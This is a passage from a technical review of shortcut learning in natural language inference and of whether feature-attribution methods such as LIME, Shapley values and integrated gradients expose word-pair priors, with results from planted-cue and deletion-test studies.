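A larger difficulty is that a pair's prior also reflects what the words mean. "Sunset" and "sunrise" occur mainly in contradictions because the sun cannot rise and set at once. A network that had learned the meanings would give the same answer for this pair as one that had learned only the counts. A simple classifier in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) gives an idea of how closely word relations match correct labels. It relies mainly on whether the things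 and attributes in the two sentences are equivalent or opposed, or whether one is more general than the other, according to an outside knowledge base. On a set of plain sentences with only entailments and contradictions, it is right 96% of the time, against 98% for RoBERTa, a large pretrained network. Any classifier that does this task well will make predictions that correlate with the word pairs.

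The confound also affects the contrary cases. Suppose that "big" in the premise and "small" in the hypothesis occur mostly in neutral examples, such as a premise about a big dog and a hypothesis about a small boy. A network trained on these examples has had few chances to learn that the two words are opposites. If it then fails to predict a contradiction between a big dog and a small dog, its prior may have outweighed what it had learned about the words, or it may never have learned what they mean. By definition, the prior overrides that knowledge only if removing the prior would change the prediction, and the swapping experiment cannot remove it.

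The hypernym pairs have the confound in another form. To test whether polarity influences the predictions, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues used a chi-square test, which measures whether the predictions vary with polarity more than chance would explain. This works for swapped antonyms because the correct label is always contradiction, so a perfect classifier's predictions would not vary. For hypernyms, the correct label depends on which word is in which sentence. With "footbridge" in the premise and "bridge" in the hypothesis, entailment is both the likely label in training and the likely correct answer, so even a perfect classifier's predictions would vary with polarity. The strong links between polarity and predictions that the researchers found for all three networks on unswapped hypernyms, and on hypernyms in identical sentences, are therefore weak evidence of reliance on a prior.

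On swapped hypernyms in their original sentences, the link was clear only for the decomposable attention model. The $p$-value was 0.03 for the conditional encoder and 0.06 for ESIM, while the researchers required less than 0.0001. A $p$-value of 0.06 means that unrelated quantities would show a link at least this strong in 6% of samples. Unseen hypernym pairs caused no significant loss of accuracy either. In the original sentences, ESIM was 69% accurate on unseen pairs and 65% on swapped hypernyms as a whole, and the decomposable attention model was 78% and 69% accurate. The reported percentages are consistent with a group of 36 examples, which is too few to rule out a moderate loss. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggest that these two networks obtained the relation from their word embeddings, which come from a large body of unlabelled text and partly record which words are more general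 than others. Whether two words are opposites seems harder to learn from embeddings.

Insensitivity hurt accuracy more than polarity did. In the original sentences, the hypernym swap changed the correct label of about 42% of the examples. ESIM was right on 32% of these and the conditional encoder on 27%, both worse than guessing among three labels. In a further test, the researchers replaced one antonym with a word close in meaning to the other, so that a sentence about an elderly woman on a bench was paired with one about an "aged mother" instead of a "young mother". This changed the correct label of about half of the contradictions. ESIM made 131 errors on 294 such examples, and in 100 of those errors it gave the same label as before the change. It seems to have based its prediction on how closely the whole example resembled one from training. This is also a failure to use the sentence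 at hand, but a word-pair prior doesn't explain it. It also makes the antonym results look better than they should, since a network that didn't register the antonym swap would lose no accuracy.

### How often the pair occurred in training

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) measured how many examples of a word pair a network needs in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*. They took premises from SNLI's training data and made each hypothesis by replacing a single word or short phrase, so that a man holding a saxophone became a man holding an electric guitar. Crowd workers checked the labels. Of the 8,193 examples, 7,164 are contradictions. Estimated human accuracy is 94.1% on this test and 87.7% on SNLI's own test set. ESIM's accuracy fell from 87.9% on SNLI to 65.6% on the new test, and the decomposable attention model's fell from 84.7% to 51.9%.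 A program that only looked up the relation between the two words in WordNet, a hand-made database of word meanings, was right 85.8% of the time.

ESIM's accuracy on the contradictions rose steeply with the number of training contradictions that had the same pair in the same order.

| Training contradictions with the pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
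| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

Five to nine examples of a word pair were enough for an accuracy above 90%. Glockner and colleagues take this as evidence that the network can learn what words mean, but very inefficiently. One could equally say that it learned to answer "contradiction" when "red" and "blue" appear. We cannot tell which description is right from these results, because the usual label of a frequent pair is also the correct one in this test. The pairs at the right of the table also tend to consist of common words. ESIM scored 96% on colours and 3% on planets, and its training included far more material of every kind on colours.

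The left of the table matters as much for explanations, because most possible word pairs never occur in SNLI. For many new sentences, a network therefore has no pair association to follow and must get its answer from something else. The decomposable attention model appears to use word similarity. Words that people use in similar contexts, such as "Mexico" and "Peru", have similar embeddings, and the model correctly classified 46% of the contradictions whose two words were only moderately similar but 20% of those whose words were most similar. It apparently treated closely related words as the same word, which would also explain the 12 entailments among the 40 unseen antonym pairs. ESIM correctly classified 99.7% of the synonym pairs, compared with 70.5% for the WordNet program. Glockner and colleagues suspect that it did so well because the two sentences had nearly all their words in common,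 and not because it recognised the synonyms.

### Shared words in a different order

A preference for entailment when two sentences share their words is a general word-pair prior that applies to every pair in which a word matches itself. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) looked for this prior in networks trained on MultiNLI. MultiNLI has 2,158 entailments whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and 261 examples of the same form with another label, so 89% of the examples of this form are entailments. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the premise contains a negation, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A network could handle these by learning a separate rule about negation.

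To test the networks, McCoy and colleagues wrote sentence templates and used them to generate 30,000 examples, a collection they named HANS. The premise and hypothesis share words in every example, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them. For instance, "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge". In other templates, the hypothesis is a run of words from the premise that misleads when it stands alone. "The senator near the lawyer danced" contains the words "the lawyer danced", but it was the senator who danced.

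The researchers tested the decomposable attention model, ESIM, BERT (then one of the best models available), and SPINN, a network that receives each sentence with its grammatical structure. All four labelled nearly all the entailments correctly, but they mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailments, where guessing would give 50%. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments depended on the construction. It was right 49% of the time on sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", which does not mean that the doctor resigned, and 39% of the time on sentences like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not mean that the actor saw the doctor. It was right 0% of the time when the subject and object changed places. Its accuracy on MultiNLI itself was 84%.

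HANS is also hard for crowd workers, who were right 76% of the time, compared with 97% for three linguists. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so their errors are very unlikely to have come from a habit of treating shared words as a sign of entailment.

This is much better evidence for an override than the antonym experiment. It rests on thousands of conflict cases instead of a few dozen, and when both sentences contain the same words and differ only in order or grammar, unfamiliarity with a word's meaning cannot explain the result. McCoy and colleagues also came close to removing the prior. They retrained each network on MultiNLI plus 30,000 HANS-type examples, about 8% of the size of the original training set, in which shared words did not predict entailment. The networks then did very well on HANS, except for the decomposable attention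 model, which has no access to word order. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI did not fall. BERT and ESIM were therefore already capable of using word order, but MultiNLI had too few examples that required it.

The added examples also taught the networks particular constructions. To see how far this explained the improvement, the researchers left some constructions out of the added data and tested on those. BERT handled several of them. But when the researchers left out the passive sentences that are entailments, BERT got every one of these wrong, probably because the added data still contained many passives that were not entailments, which led it to replace one learned prior with another.

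SPINN's results bear on the more general question of what a network learns when two features of the text occur together in training. "The words are shared" and "the meaning follows" both fit nearly all of MultiNLI's examples of this form. If two features always coincided, the labels could not distinguish them, and only examples in which they differ would show which one a network had learned. SPINN trained on the same data as ESIM and was about ten points less accurate on MultiNLI, yet it did better on the HANS examples that misuse a phrase or clause from the premise. The design of a network therefore helps determine which feature it learns, and even a careful count of words and labels shows only what a network could have learned.

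### Changing the premise

Other experiments have found that networks do use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, started with examples that a hypothesis-only model labels correctly, whose hypotheses therefore contain strong clues to the label. They then edited only the premise so that a different label became correct. RoBERTa, trained on both sentences, was able to follow the edits despite the clues in the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger argue that a high hypothesis-only score describes the dataset and does not justify conclusions about a network trained with the premise.

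*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets, and to language models that receive a few worked examples in their instructions instead of further training. It concluded, less reassuringly, that networks given the whole input may still rely on part of it, depending on the task and the data. Proebsting and Poliak, who found that labels were easy to predict from machine-written hypotheses alone, likewise leave open how much such clues harm a network that also receives the premise.

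These results are compatible with those of Sanchez Carmona and colleagues, since a network can use the premise without reading it as a sentence. An edit that changes the correct label usually brings in new words, which form new pairs with the hypothesis words. If the premise "A man is sleeping" becomes "A man is jogging", a network could give the right new label for "A man is running" by switching from one word-pair prior to another. Editing the premise is therefore a good test for priors on hypothesis words, but to test for word-pair priors, the edit has to keep the pair and change what the rest of the sentence implies about it. For example, the edited premise could say that the man was sleeping and is now jogging.

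In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) tried to measure reliance on the hypothesis in SNLI. Mathew trained a small version of ELECTRA in the ordinary way, and again with less weight on examples where a hypothesis-only model was confident. Each example's weight is $1/(c^{\lambda} + \epsilon)$, where $c$ is the hypothesis-only model's confidence, $\lambda$ is 1.5 and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Accuracy hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of examples on which ELECTRA agreed with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45%.

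Agreement with the hypothesis-only model is easy to misread, because even a classifier that is always right agrees with that model exactly as often as the model is right. Mathew gives two figures for the model's accuracy, 45.8% in the results table and 57.7% elsewhere. If the lower figure is correct, ordinary training produced about four points more agreement than perfect classification would. If the higher one is correct, both networks agreed with the hypothesis-only model less often than a perfect classifier would. The study also reports better accuracy on 150 examples with negation and many shared words, 82.7% against 78.9%, a difference of about six examples. These results are consistent with a small reliance on the hypothesis in a small network, but they are weak evidence for it.

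### Familiar statements and common verbs

A large language model that answers NLI questions from instructions alone may not have been trained on labelled SNLI examples, so a word pair may have no usual label in its training data. Its developers may not disclose the training text, which is too large to search anyway. Researchers have therefore looked for other shortcuts the model could use instead of the premise.

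In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, all now several generations old, endorse a hypothesis because it is familiar. They used short statements about named people, places and things, and had each model judge whether the hypothesis by itself was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one, so that the premise no longer supported the hypothesis. For instance, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail that he is a politician from Texas. The models were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to call such a pair an entailment when they had judged the hypothesis true. A check by hand found that 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis, too few to explain a doubling unless nearly all of them were paired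 with familiar hypotheses.

McKenna and colleagues then changed the names without changing the logic. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same is true of any other country and food. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names, 66.5% with random names that are rare in the news, and 55.3% with random names that are common in the news. The models seem to use names to recall facts, and a well-known name in an unfamiliar statement makes them miss more entailments than an obscure one does. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

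The effect on accuracy was large but uneven. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when familiarity pointed to the right label and 10.8 when it pointed to the wrong one. On the same data, PaLM fell from 79.1 to 31.5, but on RTE-1, an older and more varied test, it fell only from 87.1 to 83.4.

A language model's preference for familiar statements has a similar effect to a hypothesis-only model, since in both cases the premise loses its influence on the answer. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the origins differ. A hypothesis-only model learns from labelled examples how workers write contradictions, whereas a language model's preference comes from the ordinary text it was first trained on. The preference is therefore not strictly a learned prior in the sense of how often a word occurs with a label, and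 balancing the labels in an NLI dataset would not remove it.

McKenna and colleagues also found a bias that is closer to a word-pair prior, because it depends on one expression in each sentence. With a random premise and the names masked, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to label the pair an entailment when the premise's verb phrase was rarer than the hypothesis's as when it was more common. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, followed this up with newer models and found the same pattern in the training data. In four NLI datasets, the hypothesis's verbs are on average more common than the premise's in entailment examples and less common in the other examples. They split a test set into examples that fit this pattern and examples that go against it, and scored four models before and after further training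 on one of the datasets.

| Model | Fits pattern, before | Fits pattern, after | Against pattern, before | Against pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on NLI data strengthens reliance on frequency and weakens the ability to reason in the opposite direction. The table supports the first claim better than the second. For the three smaller models, the gap widened mainly because scores on fitting examples rose, while scores on the other examples moved by less than three points either way. The largest model barely changed.

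Frequency raises the same problem as antonyms, because it also reflects meaning. Whispering is a kind of talking, so "X whispers to Y" entails "X talks to Y", and general words like "talk" are more common than specific ones like "whisper". Cheng and colleagues found that in WordNet the more general verb of a pair is on average about three times as frequent as the more specific one. A model that had learned nothing about frequency, but could tell which of two verbs is more general, would therefore also do better on examples that fit the frequency pattern. The random premises of McKenna and colleagues are better evidence, because two verb phrases paired at random are seldom related in this way, and the models still favoured entailment when the hypothesis had the more common one.

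## The view that the explanation is right and the model is wrong

Suppose a classifier labels the jogging example a contradiction, and an attribution method highlights "sleeping" and "running". On one view, the explanation is correct because the classifier relied on that pair of words, and anyone who reads the two sentences can see that the pair was a bad basis for the label. This view holds that a faithful explanation of a bad decision should look bad, and that a method that highlighted "now jogging" instead would hide the fault. It also implies that the classifier or its training data needs repair.

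The view draws its strength from a weakness of accuracy scores. Test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and contain the same patterns, so a classifier that follows a learned association does well on them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argued that explanations could reveal what such scores conceal, and proposed a method called LIME to produce them. LIME makes many copies of a text, removes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then looks for a simple formula $g$, in which each word that is present adds a fixed amount, that comes close to the classifier's output $f$. It chooses the amounts that minimise

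$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $z$ runs over the copies and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original text $x$. The amounts are the attribution scores, and a cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier correctly labelled 94% of the messages kept out of training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

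The case is persuasive, but Ribeiro and colleagues had no independent record of what the classifier used. The count for "Posting" makes the highlight believable but does not prove it correct. They also concede that there may be no faithful explanation of this form when a classifier behaves in a very non-additive way even on texts close to the original. Checking whether a method highlights what a model relies on requires a model for which this is already known.

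### Planting a cue

Researchers can get such a model by putting a shortcut into the training data themselves. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with three datasets: SST2, which consists of short pieces of film reviews; IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with altered copies of its texts. They inserted tokens absent from the original data, such as #0 and #1, into each copy and set its label by one of three rules.

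- *Single token*: #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- *Token in context*: #0 and #1 have those meanings only if a third made-up token is also in the text.
- *Ordered pair*: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

For the rules that need two tokens, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that neither token was informative by itself. Of these cues, the ordered pair is the closest to a word-pair prior. All the information is in the arrangement, as with "red" and "blue" in the invented table of colour words.

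Two checks established that the models relied on the cue, both using test texts that all contained it. A model trained on the mixed data had to be almost always right, and models of this kind scored at least 99.7%. A model trained only on the original data had to do no better than chance, and these scored 50%. Nothing else in those texts could therefore have been much help, so the planted tokens must be the most important ones. Learning the cue lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points on average, so an ordinary accuracy score would hardly have revealed it.

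Bastings and colleagues then asked how many of the cue's tokens each attribution method ranked in first place, for single-token cues, or in the first two places, for the other cues. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word. The table averages their results over the three datasets. The slope for a word is a list of numbers, or vector, with one number for each number in the word's embedding, and "gradient length" uses the length of that vector as the score. Integrated gradients appears twice, once with a placeholder token as the reference input and once with zeros.

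| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
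| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

On the ordered pair, gradient length is nearly perfect for BERT but the worst method for the LSTM, while gradient times input is the best for the LSTM but joint worst for BERT. Both networks demonstrably used the same cue, so a difference in what they relied on cannot explain these results. The single token would also have been a misleading test, because four of the five methods found it every time in the LSTM, but none of those four did so for either two-token cue.

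A score near 0.5 on a two-token cue often means that the method found one token and missed the other. For the LSTM, a reader going down the ranking by gradient length must cover an average of 15 tokens to find both tokens of the ordered pair in SST2, where texts average only about 20 tokens, and 50 in IMDB. For BERT, the top two are enough. Someone who saw only "sleeping" highlighted in the jogging example would wrongly suspect a word prior and look for the fault there.

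Small choices also affect the precision. Averaging the numbers in BERT's slopes instead of taking their length lowers it to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. All these figures come from a single training run of each model.

So the view holds when the attribution method suits the network and the kind of cue, because the method can then expose a learned association. Bastings and colleagues recommend checking this in advance by planting a cue of the suspected kind and seeing which method recovers it. Even then, gradient length has no sign, so it gives #0 and #1 high scores whichever label they produce. The highlights show which tokens matter but not that their order determines the label, and Bastings and colleagues accept that scores of this kind do not reveal interactions between tokens.

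### Following a cue through the network

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used more natural cues and traced them inside the model. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label IMDB reviews as positive or negative. They cut each review to about two sentences, around an actor's name where there was one, and arranged for one actor's name (the "Good actor") to appear only in positive training reviews and another's (the "Bad actor") only in negative ones. They put the names into only 72 reviews, about 0.3% of the training set.

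| Correct label | Original name | Good actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Changing one name in a negative review could thus halve the model's accuracy. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review whose actor was associated with the wrong label. Even an imperfect association lowered accuracy on these reviews, by 4 points when the names appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and a fifth of those had the opposite label.

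To find the parts of GPT-2 responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran it on positive reviews with the Bad actor's name, and again with a random name of the same length and gender. They then copied the internal values of one component at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the scores for the two labels changed. Two kinds of component stood out. One is a block in the first layer that processes each word separately and seems to retrieve features of the name. The other is a few *attention heads* near the end of the network, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. These heads pick up the name's features and shift the model towards one label at the position where it gives its answer. The strongest head is in the last layer, and two weaker ones are in the layer before.

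As a check, they put the Bad actor's values for these components into runs with a random name. This restored 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so other parts of the network account for the rest.

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the label is in effect fixed before the model has processed the whole review. This describes the name's contribution well, since that contribution depends largely on the name and little on what the reviewer wrote about the film. But it is too strong for the final label, because the model still correctly classified a third of the negative reviews with the Good actor. The name's contribution is only one part of the sum, and the rest of the review sometimes outweighs it, much as "now jogging" could have outweighed the pair if its evidence had been stronger.

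From this mechanism they derive an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution, which traces a head's contribution towards a label back to the words that produced it. They report that the method detects shortcuts effectively, and that switching off the heads involved greatly reduces a shortcut's effect with little harm to the rest of the classification. Switching off a few heads comes close to removing a prior from a trained network, which is what is needed to establish an override. The evidence comes from one small model and a cue the researchers chose, so they knew which words to swap when searching for the heads responsible.

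### Weaknesses of the deletion test

When no cue has been planted, researchers usually use a deletion test to show that an explanation is faithful. One version removes the highlighted words and measures how far the model's confidence falls, where a larger fall suggests a more faithful explanation. Another keeps only the highlighted words, so a smaller fall is better. Both versions have problems that are especially awkward in NLI.

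Removing a single word rarely changes much. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) tested a BERT classifier that was right on 90.9% of e-SNLI examples. Deleting one token lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points on average, while deleting about half the tokens lowered it by 25.7. A small effect does not show that a word was unimportant, because other words may point to the same label. Without "sunset" and "sunrise", the sentences about a soccer game and a basketball game still contradict each other because the sports differ, so each clue looks dispensable on its own even though the model may use both.

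The result also depends on how the test removes words. Pham and colleagues compared four attribution methods on e-SNLI. When the test deleted words, the method that scores a word by deleting it ranked first, and the one that replaces the word with likely alternatives ranked last. When the test replaced words instead, the replacement method ranked first. Each test favoured the method that resembles it, as the test by Tongloy and colleagues did.

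Removing many words from a text produces one unlike any that the model learned from. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that this is a problem because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On a kind of text that never occurred in training, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers with which training began. Hase, Xie and Bansal find this objection stronger than the usual one, that confidence may fall only because the text is odd, since removing the word did change the prediction of a given trained model. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To score a word, one replaces it with the mask token and compares the outputs. But the model never saw a mask token with a label, so nothing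 in its training fixed the output against which the method compares every word.

Experiments by Hase and colleagues on SNLI suggest that the effect is large. They tried random selections of words, each at most half of the text, and kept the best. Ordinary BERT models were about 1.5 points *more* confident on these selections than on the full text. Hase and colleagues then trained other models on both whole and cut-up texts, so that fragments were familiar. These models were about 15 points less confident on the best random selections than on the full text. Much of the explanations' apparent success had come from the ordinary models' unpredictable behaviour on fragments.

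This training lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but the resulting explanations describe a different model from the one somebody wanted to understand. In NLI, the training may also strengthen learned priors, because it pairs the few remaining words with the label of the whole example and so rewards the model for guessing the label from those words.

Pham and colleagues doubt that unnatural text matters when only one word is missing, because accuracy falls so little. Their argument is reasonable for single deletions, though a model's label can stay the same while its confidence shifts for the wrong reasons. The argument does not apply to LIME or to any test that removes most of the text.

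### Deleting words or replacing them

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) focuses on how words are removed from the input. It keeps the fifth of the words that an explanation method scores highest and either deletes the others or replaces them with words from other examples. It then measures how much of the model's original confidence remains, relative to its confidence on an empty input. In the paper's illustration, a model gives the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive, and an empty review 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50)$, or 79%, of the signal. When the other words are replaced instead of deleted, the score is 0.61, and the two words preserve only 39% of the signal.

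Removing almost any words has some effect, so they repeat the procedure with 50 random sets of the same number of words and report the win rate, which is how often the highlighted words do better. Random highlights would have a win rate of 50%. The table gives the win rates on e-SNLI for attention scores, which measure how much weight the network's attention heads give to each word, averaged over all heads and layers.

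| Model | Others deleted | Others replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 85.2% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Mistral (7B) | 71.1% | 67.5% |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 63.7% | 65.5% |

In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2, the same highlights are among the best in the table by one test and worse than random by the other. The other six models stay above 60% on both tests. Over the study's four tasks, the choice of removal moved 5 of 28 results across the 55% line that Basu and Chakraborty set for positive evidence. Gradient-based scores for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI got about 83% with both kinds of removal. Basu and Chakraborty advise using both and trusting a result when the two agree.

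Agreement is reassuring, but replacement has its own weakness in NLI. Basu and Chakraborty filter out replacement words known to signal a label, which for e-SNLI meant only 13 words. A list of single words cannot block pairs, so a replacement in the hypothesis may form a new pair with a word that remains in the premise. Results also vary with the wording of the instructions: across three versions of the e-SNLI prompt, the win rate of gradient-based scores for GPT-2 ranged from 14.7% to 68.6%. GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time with each version, so these tests measured how well the scores explained guesses.

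### Planted and natural cues

Defenders of the view can reply that these objections don't apply to the evidence from planted cues. Bastings and colleagues used accuracy alone to establish what their models relied on, without deleting any words, and Eshuijs and colleagues replaced one name with another, which leaves a normal sentence. Both groups knew the right answer before they judged any explanation. This is a good reply, and it makes planted cues the best evidence that an explanation's highlights can expose a learned association.

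But the cues in these experiments are simpler than those in real data. The tokens used by Bastings and colleagues have no meaning, follow a rule without exceptions and occur in a sixth of the training texts. In SNLI, even "sleeping" does not always occur with the same label, and a word like "people" is only weakly associated with one. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) objects that artificial cues are often easy to spot without any explanation. It cites an experiment in which other researchers inserted "text" or "video" at random places in film reviews, producing sentences like "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". Idahl, Lyu and colleagues made a more natural cue by deleting every negative review that contained "movie", without editing the rest. The resulting model was right on only 47.5% of test reviews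 with "movie", although the cue affected fewer than 3.3% of texts.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) moves further away from single-word cues. A cue can be any of several synonyms, a writing style or a concept, and its strength can be adjusted. A style is not located in any particular word, so it is unclear what a faithful method should highlight. Bastings and colleagues left such cues out for much the same reason. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT favors entailment when two sentences share their words. This preference raises the same difficulty, because every shared word is part of the cue.

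For word-pair priors, the greater difference is that the planted cues are obviously irrelevant to the task. No sensible reader would decide the label from "Posting" in a message about atheism, #0 in a film review or an actor's name, so a highlight on them is enough to arouse suspicion if people notice it. "Sleeping" and "running", by contrast, are the words a careful reader would compare. A faithful method would highlight them in the jogging example, where the classifier is wrong, and also when the premise is "A man is sleeping", where it is right.

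## The view that word scores cannot show what the model did

Critics of word scores argue that highlighting the same two words in both cases causes confusion because the display cannot show how the classifier used them. A single number for each word cannot represent an effect that depends on two words together, and it looks the same whether the word's influence comes from the sentence or from the training data. The number may also reflect the attribution method's tendency to pick certain words. On this view, the classifier in the jogging example may well be at fault, but highlights on "sleeping" and "running" cannot establish that, and users need a different kind of explanation.

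The complaint applies even to highlights that people make. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) holds that the highlighted words in e-SNLI are part of an explanation but "cannot be regarded as explanations", because they leave out much of what a reader needs to see why the label follows. A reader who sees "sleeping" and "running" highlighted still has to supply the fact that nobody does both at once.

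### Dividing a pair's contribution between two words

In the jogging example, the log odds of contradiction were 0.697, the sum of −0.693 for the class, 2.890 for the pair ("sleeping", "running") and −1.5 for "now jogging". In the Shapley calculation, inserting the first word of the pair changes nothing, and inserting the other adds the whole 2.890. Each comes after the other in half of the orders, so each gets 1.445. "Now jogging" gets −1.5 in every order. The scores sum to 1.390, the difference between the final log odds of 0.697 and the class's −0.693. Integrated gradients gives the same scores if one treats each word as a switch that slides from 0 to 1, and the pair's term as 2.890 times the product of its two switches.

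The arithmetic is correct, but the score of 1.445 does not correspond to anything the classifier does with "sleeping". The word contributes nothing without "running", and the two words together contribute 2.890.

A second invented classifier makes the loss of information clearer. It replaces the pair term with word priors, so "sleeping" and "running" each add 1.445 on their own, and is otherwise the same. Its Shapley values for the jogging example are also 1.445, 1.445 and −1.5. The table gives each classifier's probability of contradiction when some words are missing, with "now jogging" always present.

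| Words present | Classifier with a pair prior | Classifier with two word priors |
|---|---|---|
| "sleeping" and "running" | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| only "sleeping" | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| only "running" | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

From the scores alone, nobody could tell whether removing "sleeping" would lower the probability to 0.10 or to 0.32.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, in a model without interactions, a feature's score depends only on that feature's own term. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. Suppose a user looks at the scores to choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds to a small change in one feature, such as that it rises or that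 it falls. If the models under consideration are varied enough, no rule for choosing is guaranteed to do better than random guessing, because infinitely many pairs of models have the same scores but behave quite differently near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues explain that completeness forces the scores to add up to a quantity that has little to do with the user's question, and that the scores also depend on what the model does around the reference input, which may be far from the text at hand.

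The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models a network could represent, and training may seldom produce such cases. It also assumes features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, whereas a word is either present or absent. The accompanying experiments use tables of data and images, not text. Still, the two invented classifiers show that the same problem can occur with whole words and very simple models. To learn how a model responds to a changed input, the authors recommend running it on that input.

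Word scores are no better at separating a prior from a reading of the sentence. With the plain premise "A man is sleeping", "sleeping" and "running" again get 1.445 each, but here contradiction is the right label. A display that includes negative scores would look different in the two cases, since "now jogging" would appear in one of them as evidence against the label. That is useful, but it shows only that the two words outweighed the evidence against the label. It doesn't show that "sleeping" got 1.445 regardless of whether the man was still asleep.

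A deletion test does not expose the problem either. Deleting "sleeping" from the jogging premise lowers the probability of contradiction from 0.67 to 0.10, so the highlight passes easily, and correctly, because the classifier did use the word. But deleting it from the plain premise lowers the probability by the same 0.57, from 0.90 to 0.33.

### What the reference input hides

The scores in the example leave out the class's −0.693 because they explain only the difference between the output for the text and the output for the reference input, and the class prior is part of both. The omission does little harm when the labels are equally common. Suppose that four fifths of the training examples had been contradictions and that the word terms had stayed the same. The class would then contribute $\ln 4 = 1.386$, the total would be 2.776, and the probability of contradiction would be 0.94 instead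 of 0.67. Half of that total would come from the class, and the classifier would call an empty text a contradiction with probability 0.80. The word scores would still be 1.445, 1.445 and −1.5.

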